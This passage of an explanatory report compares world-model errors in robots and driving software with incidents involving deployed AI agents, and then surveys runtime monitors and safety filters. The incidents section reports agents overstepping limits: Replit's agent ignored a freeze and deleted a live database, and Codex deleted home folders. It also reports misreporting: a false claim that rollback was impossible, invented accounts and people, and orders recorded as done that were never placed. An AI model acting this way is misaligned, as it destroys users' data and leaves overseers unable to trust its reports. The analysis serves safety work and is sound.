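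In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. The original experiment had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so the network began with no information about which bins were neighbours. After training on 20 billion tokens, it had learned the order of the bins only approximately. It is hard to calculate a force that depends on distance without accurate distances, so this part of the failure is closer to a problem of perception than to ignorance of physics.

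Liu and colleagues then gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Networks that could use 100 past positions represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly but the forces only roughly. Those that could use only two represented the forces almost perfectly, because two recent positions are enough to work out how a planet is moving but too few to fit an ellipse.

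The network that fitted ellipses also made better long-range predictions. It was therefore the better model for that task by the standard of value equivalence, but it would be a bad model for answering questions about forces.

These experiments used simpler orbits than the original. Liu and colleagues also knew that the answer was Newton's law when they chose to limit the network to two positions. Designers of a household robot have no such formula to guide their choices. The tests by Liu and colleagues show that the forces can be read from the network's internal activity, but not that the network would use them in a new task.

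In Othello, Vafa and colleagues found direct evidence that networks keep the information their training rewards. They trained a network to reconstruct the board from the moves so far. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. Beckmann and colleagues' taxi network also grouped places by their legal turns. Such grouping is efficient for choosing legal moves, and it protected the taxi from many mistakes. But it could cause errors if the task changed to counting the pieces on the board, which requires details the network had merged.

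### Tests on general-purpose language models

The taxi and orbit networks were trained only on turns and coordinates. General-purpose language models are also trained on text about maps, gravity and many other subjects, so they may have information that a specialised network lacks. The same two research projects included small tests of general-purpose models, though the models tested are now old.

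In 2024 Vafa and colleagues gave eight language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the whole arrangement. The researchers then gave each model two different sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible, and asked which further statements could be true. The answers should have been the same for both sets, but GPT-4 scored 21% for consistency and the best model scored 53%.

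A year later, Vafa and colleagues tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on orbits. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the others. Most of the predictions were poor, although a single example would be enough for anyone who recognised the numbers as gravity, because the force multiplied by the square of the distance is constant within one solar system.

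However, the prompt did not label the numbers as forces. Models of that generation could state Newton's law when asked, so they had the information but failed to apply it to an unlabelled column of figures. A fairer test would add the sentence "these are gravitational forces" to see whether the predictions improved. The sample also included only five solar systems.

Neither result may hold for the models of late 2026, which are far better at mathematics and at long tasks. The test designs are still useful because they are easy to repeat and detect a weakness that a high score on the main task can hide.

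### Traffic models that expect to control every car

Driving experiments can separate the world model from the planner more directly. Most give the software the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles as numbers instead of camera images, so poor perception can explain few of the failures. For the same reason, the results can't show how much worse the software would do with a dirty camera lens.

Some developers want to train driving software inside a learned traffic simulator, an explicit world model that predicts how surrounding cars will respond to the driverless car's actions. In *Beyond Simulation*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) tested three such simulators on 4,393 recorded scenes. They first let each simulator move every vehicle, then made one car repeat its recorded movements while the simulator moved only the others.

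In one scene, the recorded car stops at a traffic light that turns yellow. When the simulator controlled every vehicle, it drove this car through the junction without slowing. When the car stopped instead, the simulated car behind did not react and ran into it. A planner trained in this simulator could learn that stopping at yellow lights causes crashes.

Schofield and colleagues counted a simulator as confused if its realism score fell by more than 0.05 when it no longer controlled the one car. The score combines nine measures, including speed, collisions and distance to other objects.

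| Simulator | Realism score with full control | Scenes in which it was confused |
|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |

GUMP scored better than TrafficBots on realism, the standard measure, but was confused twice as often. A developer who chose by realism alone would therefore have picked the worse model for training a planner. TrafficBots' confusion rate rose to 24.8% when the researchers also scored the vehicles that most directly affected the recorded car.

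The cause seems to be that TrafficBots and GUMP were never trained with a driver they didn't control. They learned by moving all the vehicles together, so every car's movements during training fitted the others'. SMART, which learned by predicting from recorded traffic instead of from its own simulated traffic, was hardly affected. Google's test car made a related error in 2016 when it assumed that a bus would yield.

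Part of the confusion may come from the test itself. The recorded car can't react either, so it may hit a simulated car that has moved somewhere reasonable but different from where the real one was. SMART faced the same recorded cars and still had a low rate, which suggests that this problem is small.

The researchers repaired much of the fault in TrafficBots by making a random 10% of vehicles follow their recorded paths during training. The share of confused scenes fell from 16.7% to 7.2%, while the realism score barely changed, from 0.662 to 0.655. This supports the diagnosis, because the repair supplied the kind of experience that was missing. It also shows that "too little practice" and "coarse world model" are often the same explanation for a learned system, because such a system learns its model from practice.

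### Correcting a prediction inside the network

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked for predictions inside driving networks that have no separate prediction component. The researchers studied one network that imitated human drivers, one that learned by trial and error in simulation, and SMART. The data came from Waymo's public collection of driving scenes. They used linear probes, simple formulas fitted to a network's internal activity, to read off its predictions of where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later.

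The first experiment removed the other vehicles from the scene. The networks then left the road more often, even though an empty road should be easier to drive. They had apparently learned to use other cars to judge where the road went. Scenes with a single car are rare in the training data, and the problem shrank as the data grew, so a lack of such examples probably explains much of it.

The second experiment examined what happened before collisions. In the imitating network, the signal for the other vehicle's future position stayed weak until the last second. Uber's software in Tempe also recognised the danger too late. The network that learned by trial and error showed a similar pattern, though there were far fewer of its collisions to study. Looking only at collisions exaggerates the problem, however, because it leaves out the cases in which a network predicted danger early and braked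 in time.

The third experiment comes closest to the test for a model simplification, which is whether the same planner would have acted correctly with a better model. Jeon and colleagues changed only the network's internal prediction for another vehicle. In some scenes they made that vehicle appear to be heading into the car's path, and in others they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one. They then used a second probe to check whether the car's plan had changed as it should.

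| Network | Plan adapted to a predicted conflict | Plan recovered after a corrected prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human drivers | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 |
| Trial and error in simulation | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 |

Correcting the prediction repaired the plan in 20 of the 34 scenes where the original prediction was wrong, or 59%. In those 20 scenes, the wrong prediction caused the bad plan. In the other 14, the network still planned badly with the right prediction, so a better world model alone would not have been enough. With only 34 scenes, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%.

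The failures in the first column followed a pattern. When the imitating network needed to speed up to avoid a conflict, it did so in only 4 of 15 cases, but it changed its route successfully in 20 of 23. It may have learned that slowing or steering is the normal response to another car.

These numbers describe plans that the researchers read from the network, not completed drives. The probes divide the surroundings into squares 12.5 metres across, which is wider than three traffic lanes, so a plan could improve by several metres without the probes detecting it. The edit may also have disturbed the network in ways unrelated to the other vehicle's position.

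### A language model as adviser to a planner

*C-TRAIL* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) classified the failures of a driving system in which a language model advises a conventional planner. The language model receives the position and speed of each nearby vehicle, describes where that vehicle is, for example "ahead" or "left behind", and recommends an action such as slowing down. A filter estimates how far to trust this advice. The planner then simulates the results of different actions and picks one.

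Cui and colleagues sorted the failures into three groups.

| Setting | Policy errors | Model errors | Mapping errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated motorway | 52.3% | 28.6% | 19.1% |
| Recorded German motorways | 50.8% | 30.4% | 18.8% |
| Simulated roundabout | 45.1% | 35.8% | 19.1% |
| Recorded German roundabouts | 42.6% | 38.5% | 18.9% |
| Average | 47.7% | 33.3% | 19.0% |

A policy error is a bad choice between actions, as when the planner accelerated even though the system had represented a vehicle directly ahead. A model error is a gap in the description of the scene. A mapping error occurs when the system chooses the right action but carries out a different one, such as staying in lane instead of turning left. Only the model errors clearly meet the test for a simplification, so about two thirds of the failures had another main cause. Model errors were more common at roundabouts, where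 vehicles approach from more directions and their positions are harder to summarise in a few words.

In the published example of a model error, the trust filter, which was meant to remove false information, removed the true and important fact that a vehicle was approaching. The planner therefore treated the lane as clear. Uber's pause before braking in Tempe caused a similar problem.

The percentages are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. Cui and colleagues don't give the number of failures beside them or explain how they chose between categories, and many failures could fit two. For example, a planner that wavers between braking and accelerating may do so because its prediction of the car ahead is slightly wrong.

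The language models were also weak by current standards. Without the filter, they correctly described where other vehicles were only 63.4% of the time on average in the four simulated settings, although a few lines of ordinary code could calculate the answer from the coordinates. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but replacing GPT-3.5 with the much stronger GPT-4o raised the average success rate in those settings only from 84.9% to 86.2%. A better language model may therefore not remove most of the remaining failures in such a system.

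Speed is another obstacle. Cui and colleagues designed the system to make a new plan every 5 to 10 seconds, but with GPT-4o each plan took about 18 seconds, mostly spent waiting for the language model. A car at 30 mph travels about 240 metres in that time. The researchers suggest storing earlier answers or running a model on local hardware. The planner can also continue without advice when the language model is too slow, but on a real road it would often have to do so.

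## Incidents with deployed agents, and how far they match the robot cases

Foundation-model agents now work on people's files, databases and money, and some have done damage. The public record of these incidents is mostly the victim's posts, the company's reply and what the agent wrote when asked to explain itself. The agent's explanations are weak evidence because, as commenters argue in a Hacker News thread copied on frontpage, a language model asked why it did something will give a plausible answer whether or not it is true.

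### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

In July 2025 a product manager, Anuraag Gupta, was trying out Gemini CLI, a Google agent that runs commands on the user's computer. He asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the files to a new one. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Gemini correctly responded that it couldn't rename a folder from inside it, and proposed creating the new folder first and then moving the files. It ran the command to create the folder and treated the command as successful, but the folder did not exist. It then moved the files and treated that step as successful too. When it looked for the files, they were gone.

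Gupta believed that, because the destination folder did not exist, each file took the folder's name and overwrote the one before. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* accordingly lists all but one file as overwritten. But Gupta wrote that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command involved and had analysed it with an AI's help. One commenter replied that Windows refuses to move several files onto a single name. Another noted that one file should have survived under the folder's name, yet the listing showed none. It is therefore uncertain how the files disappeared, but there is better evidence that Gemini carried on without confirming that its commands had worked.

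This counts as a model simplification because moving the files would have been correct if the folder had existed. It is a single-signal state, like the landing error of the Amazon drones in Oregon. The drones registered a landing from one altitude reading, and Gemini assumed the folder existed because it had given the command to create it. In both cases the next step would have been right if the assumption had been true, but it could not be undone when the assumption was false. A second check would probably have prevented the loss.

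Checking whether the new folder existed may have been harder than it looks. Gemini repeatedly wrote that it could see only inside the project folder, and it had tried to create the new folder outside. A restriction meant to protect the user's other files may therefore have prevented the check. Gemini could still have created the folder inside the project, where the restriction would not have stopped it from checking.

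### Replit's agent and the live database

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, spent more than 100 hours in July 2025 building an app with an agent from the company Replit. On the ninth day the agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. SaaStr published its own account, but The Stack points out that Lemkin didn't post his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. The incident involved at least three separate errors.

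The first was the deletion. In SaaStr's account, the agent ran destructive commands after its database queries came back empty. It may have concluded that the database was empty, when the records were there, and it may also have assumed that its commands would affect only test data. In a post that SFist (2025) reproduces, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, described an agent "in development" deleting production data. But according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit at the time used one database for preview, testing and live data. SaaStr's staff hadn't realised this.

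If Replit's agent hadn't registered that the database held live customer data, the case resembles the mislabelled lane edge that contributed to Cruise's taxi driving off with a pedestrian underneath. In both cases, a wrong description of the surroundings would have made a harmful action look acceptable. Replit could test this by repeating the session with one added sentence stating that the database holds live customer data. If the agent still deleted the database, the cases would not match.

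The second error was ignoring a freeze. Lemkin had told Replit's agent to change nothing, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. This error should not be matched with the Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses, because the only similarity is that both broke a clear rule about staying put. Waymo traced its fault to a changed prediction, and nothing published suggests that the agent predicted anything wrongly about the freeze. The agent may have lost track of the instruction during a long session, which would be discarded history, or it may have given the instruction too little weight.

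The third error came after the deletion, when the agent claimed that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Replit's quick-start guide stated that a rollback reverses database changes. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried one anyway and got the data back. Masad said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget. This is the clearest simplification of the three because engineers could have stored the missing fact in advance, but it played no part in the deletion. The error resembles that of Cruise's collision procedure, which also chose what to do after an accident from a wrong picture of the situation. Cruise's software acted on that picture itself, whereas Lemkin could ignore the agent's claim.

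Replit now gives each published app a production database separate from its development database. This change helps whichever explanation of the deletion is right.

### A shop run by Claude

In spring 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers on Slack. Engineers had written part of its world model as text. In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes instructions that list the vending machine's capacity as about 10 products per slot. Claudius relied on notes for much of the rest because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once.

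Anthropic described the first three events in this table after the first phase. The last two come from Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), which covers a second phase with newer models and a second agent, Seymour Cash, as Claudius's manager.

| Event | What the agent took to be true | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing metal cubes | The price it offered was acceptable | The price was below cost |
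| Taking payments | Customers could pay into a certain Venmo account | It had invented the account |
| Planning a restock | It had discussed the plans with Sarah at Andon Labs | Nobody called Sarah worked there |
| Naming the manager | A vote had made an employee, Mihir, chief executive | The vote was about a name for the new agent, and one person had vouched for the result |
| Agreeing to buy onions in January at a fixed price | The contract was legal | A US law of 1958 bans such contracts |

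The cube sales count as a case of simplification because Claudius quoted prices without looking up the cost. For phase two, Anthropic made the purchase price of stock permanently visible and required Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. This is close to rerunning the scene with the missing fact added, but Anthropic also changed the model, the tools and the instructions, so nobody can tell how much the cost data contributed. The case only partly matches the robot one, because Uber's software in Tempe had measured the pedestrian's movement and discarded the record, while Claudius often hadn't looked up the cost at all.

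Claudius's discounts probably fail the test, although they look similar. An employee asked why it gave a 25% discount to Anthropic staff when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed this was a problem, announced an end to discount codes, and was offering them again within days. It had the relevant fact and could state it. Anthropic suspects training the model to be helpful made it too willing to grant requests, which would be a fault in the goal. Poor memory may also have contributed.

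The robot cases include no good match for Sarah and the Venmo account, because Claudius invented both, whereas a simplification leaves something out. The closest match is the false alarms that made Uber's test cars prone to brake unnecessarily, but a false alarm usually starts from a real sensor signal. During the Sarah episode, Claudius also promised to deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer, and nobody has found what set the episode off.

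The election matches an incident in Austin in which a Waymo car drove past a school bus after a remote employee wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. The Anthropic employee was joking and the Waymo employee was mistaken, but in both cases the system accepted one person's claim when it could have checked it.

Of these incidents, the onion contract comes closest to an experiment. Seymour Cash was ready to fix a price of $0.65 a pound for 400 pounds of onions. Then a colleague mentioned a US law that restricts such contracts, and the agent cancelled the plan. One added fact changed the action, as the test requires. However, the model may already have learned that fact in training and not applied it. Anthropic could have checked by first asking the agent whether any US law restricts onion contracts.

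Adding a manager agent, Seymour Cash, helped less than Anthropic had hoped. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic explains that the two agents had the same blind spots because they ran on the same model. The two drones in Oregon similarly shared a software fault.

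By June 2026, Andon Labs had agents running a shop and a café. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's co-founder, Lukas Petersson, as doubting that humans could do much better at vending. Petersson has a company to promote, and people still do the physical work, but the agents have clearly improved since 2025. A newer agent, Vendo, rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that told it to treat a request as official.

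Vendo still struggled when about 25 Fortune journalists flooded it with requests for conference supplies. It lost track of several orders, recorded some items as procured when it hadn't bought them, and then ordered everything the night before the event. The supplies arrived just in time. Petersson's explanation was that the agent is very good at a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once. The false procurement records are similar to a warehouse error in which software sends a robot into a cell because another robot has wrongly reported leaving it. In both cases, the system treats an action as done because it was recorded as done.

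### Codex and the home folder

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on 9 July 2026. The next day the investor Matt Shumer was using one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, for a cleanup task in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It deleted most of the files in his Mac's home folder before he stopped it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026) records that a second agent, assigned to review the work, reportedly ran the deletion command.

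Codex's deletion of users' home folders is the best-documented comparable case of 2026 because the company explained how it happened. Willison (2026) reproduces a statement by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team. The model tried to change HOME, the setting that stores the home folder's location, to point to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. According to Sottiaux, this happened mostly when users had given the agent full access and ran it without a sandbox (a restricted area that limits what it can touch) or an automatic review of risky actions.

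The statement doesn't explain why the change to HOME failed to protect the real folder. One plausible reason is that such a change normally lasts only within the session that made it, so a command run in a new session or by another agent would still use the original value. If so, the agent took HOME to mean the temporary folder when it still meant the user's own. That would be the same kind of error as Gemini's, and would match the Oregon drones for the same reason. Displaying the value of HOME before deleting anything would have taken the agent a fraction of a second.

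The other possibility is a slip in writing the command. That seems to have happened in December 2025, when Anthropic's Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac. In the log, quoted by Willison (2025), Claude explained that a command to delete three project folders also contained the symbol for the home folder. That explanation doesn't suggest a false belief about the state of the computer. The damage was almost identical to Shumer's, but only the first reading of Shumer's case involves a simplified world model.

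Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that OpenAI was changing the agent's instructions, steering users towards safer permissions and adding further safeguards. Those measures may not cover every case. According to Slashdot, the software engineer Bruno Lemos reported days after Shumer's post that the same model had deleted a production database, which confusion about a home folder doesn't obviously explain.

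### Arguments for and against carrying the lessons over

Missy Cummings of George Mason University, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, made the best-known case for treating driverless cars as a warning about other AI. She drew five lessons in her 2023 IEEE Spectrum article, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*.

1. Human errors in operating a machine give way to human errors in writing its software.
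2. The ways in which AI fails are hard to predict.
3. Estimating probabilities is not the same as exercising judgement under uncertainty.
4. Maintaining an AI system matters as much as building it.
5. Failures have effects on the wider system, such as stalled cars blocking fire engines.

Cummings argued that cars' neural networks perform poorly when the world doesn't match their training data, and that the same would be true of large language models. Her *Deploying AI* extends the lessons to any algorithmic decision maker.

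The agent incidents support some of this. Replit's shared database was a design decision, which fits the first lesson, and few people would have predicted the blue blazer. But her argument that both technologies rest on the same statistical guessing is too broad. Several robot failures came from rules that engineers wrote by hand, such as Uber's assumption that pedestrians have a goal only near a crosswalk, so a shared technology can't explain why Gemini's error resembles those failures. In each case, a planner acted on an unchecked assumption, which can happen with either hand-written rules or statistical guessing.

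Her example for the fourth lesson is also doubtful. She attributes Cruise's collision with an articulated bus to a model that assumed a normal bus's dimensions and rejected correct lidar data. She uses it to illustrate "model drift", in which the world changes and the model doesn't. In its recall filing, Cruise instead attributes the collision to a wrong prediction about the bus's hidden front section, and traces that error to a software release ten weeks earlier. If the filing is right, the error came from a change in the software rather than a change in the buses.

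Interconnects' *Cruise's collisions and adapting to AI* objects that media coverage makes everything that goes wrong look like the cars' fault, which would make the reported crashes a poor guide to other systems. This is a fair warning about news reports, but it applies less to the NTSB's reconstruction of the Tempe crash or a company's own recall filing. The Stack considers the Replit affair largely a fuss over a hobby project whose owner, Lemkin, hadn't read the instructions. He could have found the rollback feature there, but that doesn't explain why the agent deleted the data.

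Anthropic raised a more serious doubt after the first phase of its experiment, when it argued that better tools and models could fix many of Claudius's failures. The second phase largely confirmed this. But Anthropic credits the improvement mostly to making the agent check its facts and giving it tools to do so, which should help if missing facts had caused many of the losses. The results are therefore evidence that these failures are not permanent, but they also support the comparison with robots.

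### Differences between robots and agents

Agents usually have more time than robots to correct a mistake. The Oregon drones had only seconds, while Gemini could have waited an hour before moving a file. This extra time prevents failures only if something makes the agent use it to check, and neither Gemini nor, on the first reading, Codex checked.

Software can also often reverse a mistake, but even on a single computer, not every mistake is reversible. Replit's rollback restored a whole database, but Gupta's attempts to recover his files failed. An undo feature also helps little if the agent says it doesn't exist and the user believes the agent.

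Broad background knowledge should make foundation-model agents less likely to overlook a possibility entirely. An engineer had to tell Boston's driverless cars that gulls move out of the way, which a language model could have learned from text. But in most of these incidents, the agent lacked local facts that it could not have learned from its training text, such as whether a folder existed, which database was live or what a metal cube had cost.

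When an agent fails, investigators have a good record of what it did but a poor one of what it took to be true. Its log contains its commands and often some written reasoning, but the reasoning may not be what drove the action. Claudius's notes even included a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. Uber's logs, by contrast, listed a label and a predicted path for the pedestrian several times a second. The lack of a similar record for agents doesn't in itself make failures more common, but it makes them harder to diagnose and so more likely to recur after a repair.

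Few users define an operating domain for an agent. Waymo could take its cars off freeways in a day, but Anthropic told Claudius it needn't limit itself to ordinary snacks, and Shumer's agent could reach his entire home folder. An assumption that is harmless in a test folder can therefore do great damage elsewhere, even if the model is unchanged. Petersson similarly reports that agents do best in the simplest businesses.

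Finally, developers use the same model for many purposes. Replit's agent and the shop both ran on Claude models. The cars in a robotaxi fleet share tools and instructions as well as software. Agents built on one model can have different tools and instructions, so they should fail at the same time less often than identical cars do. But a flaw in a popular model can appear in a shop, a code editor and a hospital at once, and no single company would see the pattern.

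The table applies these differences to the six kinds of simplification. The entries are judgements based on a handful of cases, because nobody has published comparable rates.

| Kind | In agents, compared with robots | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missing possibility | Less likely | Training text covers more situations than an engineer's list |
| Discarded history | More likely on long jobs | The agent depends on notes and a limited stretch of text |
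| Wrong shape or body | About as likely | A software agent has no body, but it can be wrong about its own tools |
| Single-signal state | Less likely only if something forces a check | Checks are quick, but agents skip them |
| Out-of-date map | Less likely | Rereading a file is easier than resurveying a street |
| Misweighted consequence | More likely | The same command can hit a test file or a live business |

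### Predictions

If the matches between the agent incidents and the robot cases are sound, they should also hold for future incidents. Each prediction about those incidents comes with a result that would refute it.

1. Most accidental deletions by agents will involve a false assumption about the local situation, such as a folder's location or whether a command worked. A review of 30 incidents with full command logs would refute this if fewer than half did. Slips like Claude Code's would count against it.
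2. Forcing an agent to read back the target before it moves or deletes anything will prevent more losses than telling it to be careful. To test this, researchers could give one model tasks in which some commands fail silently. If 10% of runs with a warning lose data, 500 runs of each kind would usually be enough to detect a fall to 5%. Equal losses would refute the prediction.
3. A reviewing agent will miss more errors if it runs on the same model as the agent it reviews. The prediction fails if a reviewer built on a different model, equally good at finding errors in general, misses just as many.
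4. OpenAI's repair will reduce deletions involving HOME much more than other accidental deletions, just as Waymo's repair for closed ramps didn't keep its cars from driving between cones. OpenAI's logs would refute this if both kinds fell by about the same proportion.
5. Agents will record more unfinished actions as finished when they handle many jobs at once. An experimenter could give Vendo's successor the same order alone and among 100 others. If the share of false entries per order stayed the same, Petersson's explanation would be wrong, and so would this prediction.

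## Safeguards that limit what the planner can do

Engineers can't list everything that a planner's world model leaves out, but they can limit the damage those omissions cause. Designers of cars, aircraft and robot arms do this with runtime monitors, safe-distance rules, restricted operating domains, independent checks of critical facts, and fallback actions.

These safeguards all have counterparts for foundation-model agents, but few have good evidence behind them. In the table, "tested" means researchers built the counterpart and published failure rates with and without it. "In name" means the idea has carried over, sometimes into daily use, but its builders published no such comparison.

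| Safeguard | Counterpart for foundation-model agents | Carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime monitor | Filter on a robot arm's movements | Tested, in simulation |
| Runtime monitor | Layer that checks a robotaxi's planned path | In name |
| Safe-distance rule | Minimum gap between a robot arm and obstacles | Tested, as part of the filter |
| Operating domain | Flight limits for a drone; permissions for a software agent | In name |
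| Independent check | Reading back the result of an action | In name |
| Fallback action | Sandboxes, backups and undo | In name |

### The simplex design

A runtime monitor is a separate, simpler check that can block or replace the planner's chosen action while the system runs. The classic version is the three-part simplex design, which dates to the 1990s according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017).

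1. A complex planner proposes each action. It performs well, but engineers can't prove that it is safe.
2. A simple, trusted controller stands ready with a safe action, such as braking.
3. A switching rule gives the simple controller control when the planner's action would lead to danger.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares a planner backed up by a simple controller to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The simple controller must take over in time, even if it doesn't drive well.

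Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still avoid a collision. A warehouse robot moving at 2 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 2 metres per second squared, needs 1 metre to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot covers another 0.2 metres between checks, so the rule must trigger at least 1.2 metres from an obstacle. Triggering at 5 metres would also be safe, but the robot could hardly move down an aisle. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), rules that engineers work out in advance are quick to apply but can be overcautious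 in this way, while more exact checks take more computation as the machine runs.

The design is attractive mainly because its guarantee doesn't depend on how the planner works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can replace the planner without verifying the monitor again, which is useful if the planner is a neural network that they keep retraining. But the guarantee holds only if the machine behaves as the monitor's model predicts. If a wet floor halves the warehouse robot's braking, the robot needs 2 metres to stop, so a monitor that triggers at 1.2 metres will act too late.

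The best evidence that such a monitor works comes from fighter jets, where the complex planner is a human pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a monitor called Auto GCAS then levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 jets since late 2014. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 jets, perhaps because it is an older document. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups in testing without a failure. If those trials were independent, the true failure rate is very likely below one in 550.

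The design suits jets unusually well because the ground doesn't move, the jet carries a map of it, and pulling up is nearly always safe. A car has to deal with moving obstacles and has no manoeuvre that is as reliably safe.

### The aviation standard

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, turns the simplex idea into requirements for drones. The standards organisation ASTM wrote it for aircraft whose software, including AI, hasn't gone through the usual aviation checks.

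The standard adds an "input manager", which tests data before the monitor uses it. Among other things, it checks whether separately measured values are consistent with each other and with how the aircraft can move. If the false altitude readings in Oregon appeared suddenly, such a test might have rejected them, because a drone can't drop 200 feet in an instant.

Designers must also set two limits, one that the system must never cross and an earlier one at which the monitor takes over. If a drone must never fly above 400 feet, for example, the monitor might take over at 380 feet, which leaves 20 feet for the recovery. To choose that margin, designers have to count all the time from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery manoeuvre.

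The most useful concept in the standard is coverage, the set of situations in which a monitor can detect the problem and a recovery action would protect the aircraft. The last flight of the Mars helicopter Ingenuity would have been outside the coverage, because the helicopter would have had nowhere else to land even if a monitor had detected the featureless sand. ASTM requires designers to calculate the coverage and use the system only within it.

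ASTM also advises designers to set an acceptable rate of false alarms and to prevent rapid switching between planner and recovery. Uber's test cars show why false alarms matter, since Uber delayed emergency braking to avoid them. The ASTM standard, whose main worked example is the F-16 system, gives guidance on what to build, but compliance with it doesn't show how many accidents a monitor prevents.

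### Monitors for large learned models

Waymo's cars use a large learned model to propose paths. A separate onboard layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and intervenes if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo described this layer briefly in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) and in more detail in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

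This resembles the simplex design, but its checker is more complex. Waymo describes it as AI-based, with techniques that include reinforcement learning, so it is harder to verify than a rule about braking distances. It also may not be fully independent, because Waymo says the model that proposes the paths also produces signals for checking them. If that model fails to recognise a row of cones as a lane closure, the checker could miss the closure too.

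The model helps the checker by producing an explicit list of objects and road features, which the checker can test using ordinary physics. A network that turns camera images directly into steering commands doesn't produce this list. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that such purely end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety standard. Axios notes that a high standard also favours Waymo over newer rivals.

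Neither of Waymo's posts gives figures for how many paths the layer blocks or how many crashes it prevents. The cars' low injury rate reflects the whole system, not the layer alone. Waymo's cars still drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026, after the company had described the layer, and the public record doesn't show why the layer didn't stop them.

*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence from simulated robot arms. It tests a filter on the movements proposed by a vision-language-action model. The filter surrounds the gripper and every obstacle with an imaginary ellipsoid. If a proposed movement would make two ellipsoids touch, the filter changes the movement just enough to keep them apart, or stops the arm if no safe movement exists.

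The researchers compared a filter that located the obstacle once, at the start, with one that located every object again 20 times a second. The table gives the share of attempts with a collision, averaged over their four groups of tasks.

| Obstacles | No filter | Located once | Located at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still | 82% | 21% | 27% |
| Moving | 76% | 71% | 27% |

The simulator gave the obstacle's exact position to the filter that located it only once, which may explain why that filter did slightly better when nothing moved. When the obstacles moved, the filter was almost useless because its information was out of date. Amazon's morning scan in Arizona failed to protect its drones from a crane for the same reason. A monitor can therefore fail because of an outdated world model, just as a planner can.

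Even the better filter allowed a collision in about a quarter of attempts, and it protected only the gripper, not the rest of the arm. It also lowered the completion rate in the longest tasks with moving obstacles, from 63.5% of attempts to 45.5%. And the filter depends on the model, because Park and colleagues infer which object the arm is supposed to touch from the part of the image the model focuses on. If the arm reaches for the wrong cup, the filter will probably treat that cup as the target and let the gripper hit it.

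Other filters have had similar results. The safety layer in *VLSA* (2025) changes only unsafe movements, and the arm finished tasks faster because it got stuck on obstacles less often. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trained a filter to follow safety rules written in ordinary language. The filter reduced collisions, but they remained frequent on two tasks when it worked from images instead of exact positions. The paper suggests that compressing the images may have discarded information about where things were.

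The trusted backup can be a learned model. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that checks the backup's commands as the machine runs, instead of requiring advance proof that the backup is safe. In a case study with simulated F-16s, neural networks sometimes proposed unsafe commands, but the design prevented collisions.

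For an agent that works on files, the backup behavior is easy to build, because doing nothing is usually safe. The rule for when to switch to it is harder to write, because engineers can calculate where a braking car will stop but have no comparable equation for what an unfamiliar script will delete.

### A rule for following distance

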